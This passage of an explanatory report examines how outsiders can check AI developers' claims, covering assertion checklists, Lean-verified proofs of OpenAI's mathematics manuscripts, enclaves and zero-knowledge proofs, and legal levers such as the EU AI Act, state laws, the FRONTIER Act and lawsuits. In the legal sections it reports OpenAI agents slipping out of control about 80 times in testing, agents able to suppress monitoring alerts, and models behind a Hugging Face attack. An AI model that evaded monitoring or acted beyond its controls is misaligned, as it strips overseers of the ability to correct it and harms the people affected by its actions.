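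A precise written question probably makes a false answer less likely. "Did training ever penalise the model for what it wrote in its reasoning?" is harder to answer with a half-truth than "Is the reasoning reliable?", and several employees will know the true answer. Publishing the wording would also help, since any of those employees could see if the public had been misled. But METR's Sato wrote that the public report on GPT-5 omitted details and specific language from the checklist, although he said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI is better in one respect, because Apollo can report when OpenAI declines to attest to a fact.

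METR used the method again in its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire of key claims. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about that test.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that nobody outside the company could use. Some came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Outsiders can check those proofs by running them in Lean, without access to the model.

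A Lean proof writes out every step in a form that a computer can read. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the check doesn't depend on the honesty or care of the person or machine that wrote the proof. Lean (2026) lists several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, so a bug in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with another.

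Readers still need to check any axioms the author declared, because Lean's kernel accepts them without proof. The Ethereum Foundation warns that a theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms behind it. Readers also need to check that the theorem matches its title. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Replacing "primes" with "odd numbers" makes the statement trivial, but Lean would still accept a proof of it under the title "Goldbach's conjecture".

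Problems soon emerged in the manuscripts without Lean proofs. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding them.

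That left 719 manuscripts. At the end of November, Infobae still reported only three withdrawals and put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Few people are qualified to do the reading those proofs require. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

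Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. If each group represents one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%. The failures matter a great deal when judging how good the model is at mathematics, though they don't affect whether a checked theorem is true.

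OpenAI's best-known proof shows that even a Lean proof can leave readers unsure what was checked. In September the company announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and released a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the two don't match. In one lemma, for example, OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but the written argument that mathematicians want to learn from remains unchecked.

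The gap between what was announced and what was proved may be wider in a later case. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. When the committee released the Lean code, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. His tone is hostile, but anyone with the expertise can check his argument by comparing the code with the official statement. Within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to reconstruct a readable proof from the code.

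Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. Scientific American reports that experts found that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

### Which claims can these methods reach?

| Method | Claims it can help check | What readers must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | Capability scores | That the questions have not leaked |
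| Commitment | When someone recorded a score, forecast or model | That the sealed content was true |
| Secure enclave | Capability scores; searches of private records | The chip maker, and that the records are complete |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Which model gave an answer | The source of the fingerprint |
| Assertion checklist | Any claim, but especially those about process | The developer's honesty |
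| Machine-checked proof | Mathematical results | That the formal statement matches the claim |

Capability scores are the easiest claims to verify, and combining methods works best. An enclave can show that a particular model earned a particular score on secret questions, and a zero-knowledge proof could later show that customers are getting the same model.

Combining these methods can also establish one important process claim, that a model didn't train on the questions used to test it. Suppose a developer publishes a fingerprint of its finished model in March, an auditor writes new questions in April, and an enclave tests the model with that fingerprint in May. The model can't have trained on the questions, because they didn't exist when its training ended, and nobody has had to look at the training data. This doesn't work for an old benchmark, where the developer would have to prove that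 it had disclosed all of its training data, which would mean proving the whole training run. At 70 times the ordinary cost, proving a $100 million run would cost about $7 billion in computing.

An enclave could test claims about a product's effect on people by analysing private user records and releasing only the totals. But the company might leave out the records of users who came to harm. Publishing a hash of each day's records would make it harder to delete records later, but the company could still leave some out before computing the hash.

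Broad claims of absence, such as the claim that a model never gives dangerous advice, are hard to verify with any of these methods. An enclave can run a million attempts to get dangerous advice out of the model, and zero-knowledge proofs can show that the right model gave every answer, but the claim also covers prompts that nobody tried. If a model uses 200,000 different tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴²⁸ possible prompts of 1,024 tokens.

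The number of possible prompts doesn't by itself rule out a proof, since mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many cases. But a proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has a formula that separates answers that would help someone culture a pathogen from answers that wouldn't. It also needs some regularity in the model's billions of weights to cover all prompts at once, and researchers don't understand large models well enough to identify one.

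A developer can sometimes replace a broad claim about a model with a narrower one about the system around it. For example, it is practically impossible to prove that a model will never email anyone's private data, but it may be possible to prove that the program running the model has no way to send email. That program may be short enough to analyse completely, and an enclave's signature can show that it is the program that ran.

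## What can law compel that companies do not volunteer?

Most checks of a claim based on proprietary evidence need the developer's help, and a developer that has only promised to help can later refuse. Regulators can fine a company that refuses, and courts can make its executives answer questions under oath. In early December 2026, the US federal government was relying mostly on developers' promises, but three states had passed laws and the European Commission had held broad powers for four months.

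### A one-page promise

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page with four layers of checks. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator is also to assess whether the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

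The companies decide nearly everything else. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, and that the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor's reports go to the board committee. None of the four layers gives the public a right to read them, so a company could apparently comply even if it barred its auditor from publishing anything.

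Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. A public promise can still have some legal force, because consumer-protection laws forbid businesses to mislead the public. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face a lawsuit. This favours vague promises, since it is hard to prove that a company's internal controls are not "robust".

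### What regulators can already demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information late that month. It can demand the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

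A developer that refuses or answers misleadingly risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. The Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

Companies therefore have little basis for refusing the Commission on grounds of trade secrecy. But the Act obliges officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little beyond the fact of a request or a fine. The Act also mainly covers models that a company places on the European market. Experimental models that never leave the company, like those that carried out the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside it.

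American states mostly require developers to produce documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and California exempts incident reports from its public-records law.

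Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813 provides for independent bodies that verify developers' safety work, and its AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors. A register can help readers find out who an auditor is, but it doesn't give anyone access to developers' files.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a bill. The July version would require "large" developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. A developer counts as large if it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The test is modest because a company that promises little in its plan can easily pass.

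A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the plan is good enough, and would look at models used only inside the company as well as those on sale. An assessment would work like this:

1. The verifier asks for the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, without redactions. The developer may impose narrow security rules, and the report must describe any limit on the verifier's access.
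2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and to the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and explains what kind of material it removed and why.
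5. If federal or participating state officials think a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the hidden text.

This differs from METR's arrangement with Anthropic because the government receives the report before the developer can ask for changes to the finished text. Someone outside the company can also rule on a redaction, whereas METR can only say that it disagrees. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to see whether another team reproduces a finding, but nobody can order one for METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

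But the public might not have seen much more of that report under the bill. It allows redactions that are reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, and Anthropic could argue that an account of what was speeding up its research is a trade secret. The bill also exempts assessment reports given to the government from the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists could not use the Act to get them. A government official would also see the report, but the public would have to trust that official's judgment as well as the verifier's.

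The bill also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. It forbids false statements in the safety report that must accompany a new model, but it probably wouldn't cover an inflated coding score in a launch announcement.

A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying such an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

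Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. As of 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. As of 29 November, she had released an outline but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

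The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, while the new version would override only weaker state laws. The summary from Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the July version's targets, and if Congress had passed that version, Illinois might never have held its first audit. Industry wants a single national standard, and Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting rules are hardest on small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker here than for most AI rules, because hardly any small company trains a model large enough for the bill to cover.

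A bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. The Democrats will have large majorities in the new Congress, but not the two-thirds they would need to override a presidential veto.

### Suing for the evidence

A lawsuit comes closest to the contest Milgrom and Roberts described, in which two parties with opposed interests both have access to verifiable evidence. Each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its witnesses under oath. If a party disobeys an order to produce evidence, a judge may fine it or treat the disputed fact as proven. Treating the fact as proven resembles the scepticism Grossman expected from buyers when a seller withholds information.

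Before a lawsuit, officials have to rely on subpoenas. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced one in August over the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served another in September. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company had responded to the subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* takes that quotation from CyberScoop and notes that no court has tested the allegations.

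California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. He argues that the company is a public nuisance and misled people about its safeguards. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

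Whether or not Bonta wins, the case could produce evidence that METR's investigation could not. OpenAI chose the week that METR examined, but in court Bonta can ask about all 80 incidents, and a judge decides which requests are reasonable.

A plaintiff starts out knowing little more than any other outsider. In another suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief". The complaint therefore has to survive OpenAI's first attempts to have it dismissed before the Attorney General can get access to many of the company's files. This protects companies from suits filed only to uncover their secrets, but it also makes well-hidden faults the least likely to reach court.

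Copyright suits can bring out evidence that AI companies do not volunteer. In June 2025, a federal judge wrote in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in the suit brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. A random sample of that size would contain about 200 examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. An outsider would struggle to collect that many by querying the model.

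A rival can use the same powers. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from its non-profit origins. In October 2025 his lawyers questioned OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, under oath about a 52-page memo Sutskever had written criticising Sam Altman's leadership. The public learned something about how OpenAI was run, but almost nothing about whether its claims for its models were true. A rival can demand only evidence relevant to its legal complaint, and such complaints rarely depend on benchmark scores.

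Courts protect trade secrets with protective orders, which typically let the opposing party's lawyers and outside experts, but not its engineers, read the material. This is sensible in a dispute between competitors, but it excludes the people most likely to understand the material. The public sees what the parties file openly or show at trial, unless a judge seals it.

| Instrument | What it can force open | Who sees the secrets | What reaches the public | Status in early December 2026 |
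|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, the model and source code | The Commission and its experts | Little | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | State officials, for incident reports | Redacted plans | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | State officials, for incident reports | Redacted plans | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
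| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Records, systems and staff needed to assess catastrophic risk | A licensed verifier, and officials on request | A summary and a redacted report | A bill, under revision |
| Lawsuit | Documents and testimony relevant to the complaint | Opposing lawyers and experts | Open filings and trial evidence | California's suit against OpenAI has just begun |

### The FTC and Congress

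The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can act against false advertising without an AI-specific law. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing had put its accuracy on general text at 53%. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. This case comes closer to stress-testing an ordinary AI claim than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

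In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, but it generally keeps what it receives confidential unless it brings a case. It may also hinder the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a policy statement the FTC proposed in July, under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws that conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC says the FTC has no authority to do this.

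Congress can demand documents too, and it can question executives in public. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats' plans for the new Congress include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that one senator has promised a great many subpoenas. A committee could ask for METR's full report on Anthropic, as Zvi Mowshowitz proposed. But members of Congress have limited time and technical staff, and they gain more from asking a sharp question at a televised hearing than from reading 100 pages carefully.

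### Employees who talk

An investigator can demand a document only after suspecting that it exists, and employees often know which documents exist. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on serious safety incidents for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the authority to act. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

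These protections are a poor fit for the dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers. Tomek Korbak's disputed communications were with METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of the company. An engineer who takes a concern to METR instead of the attorney general gets no clear protection from SB 53, although METR is more likely to understand the concern. Legislators could fix this by protecting disclosures to auditors approved under the law.

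The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report serious incidents confidentially, but the sponsors' summary lists no protection against dismissal. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026 that would protect employees who disclose problems.

### Would compulsory scrutiny work?

A common worry is that audits will turn into checklists. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, replies that the FRONTIER Act does not prescribe a testing method. Licensed verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed.

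This answer is only partly convincing. Developers would still choose their verifiers, and competition among rating agencies made credit ratings worse when borrowers chose the agency. Revocation is also a weak threat where failures are rare. If a careless verifier's client has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year, the verifier has a 95% chance of avoiding one for ten years. The bill would also shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The power to order repeat assessments seems more useful, because it can expose careless work before anyone gets hurt.

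Leaks are also a serious risk. If four institutions hold a copy of a secret and each has a 2% chance of leaking it each year, the chance that at least one does is about 8%. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict what its yearly auditor copies and require the auditor to read records on the company's premises. It would help even more if regulators also read the most dangerous material there instead of keeping copies.

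Compulsion can also make companies less candid. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's reports, including one from October that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less, or should not run tests whose results could appear in court. General anti-deception laws do little about this, because a company that never ran a test has no result to conceal. A law that requires companies to run tests and report incidents removes the advantage of not testing. It could also lower penalties for companies that report promptly.

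Courts move slowly compared with AI development. The *Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, so the dispute over the conversations took about two years. A judgment on the July 2026 attack may come long after the models involved are obsolete. That would be too late to inform the decision to release them, but it could still establish whether OpenAI told the truth about its safeguards.

Finally, most lawsuits settle. Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion before a trial could make the rest of the evidence public. Parties also often agree to return or destroy one another's documents. An attorney general can refuse such terms more easily than a private plaintiff can, because the state is not suing mainly for compensation. Bonta could require a public account of all 80 incidents as a condition of any settlement with OpenAI.
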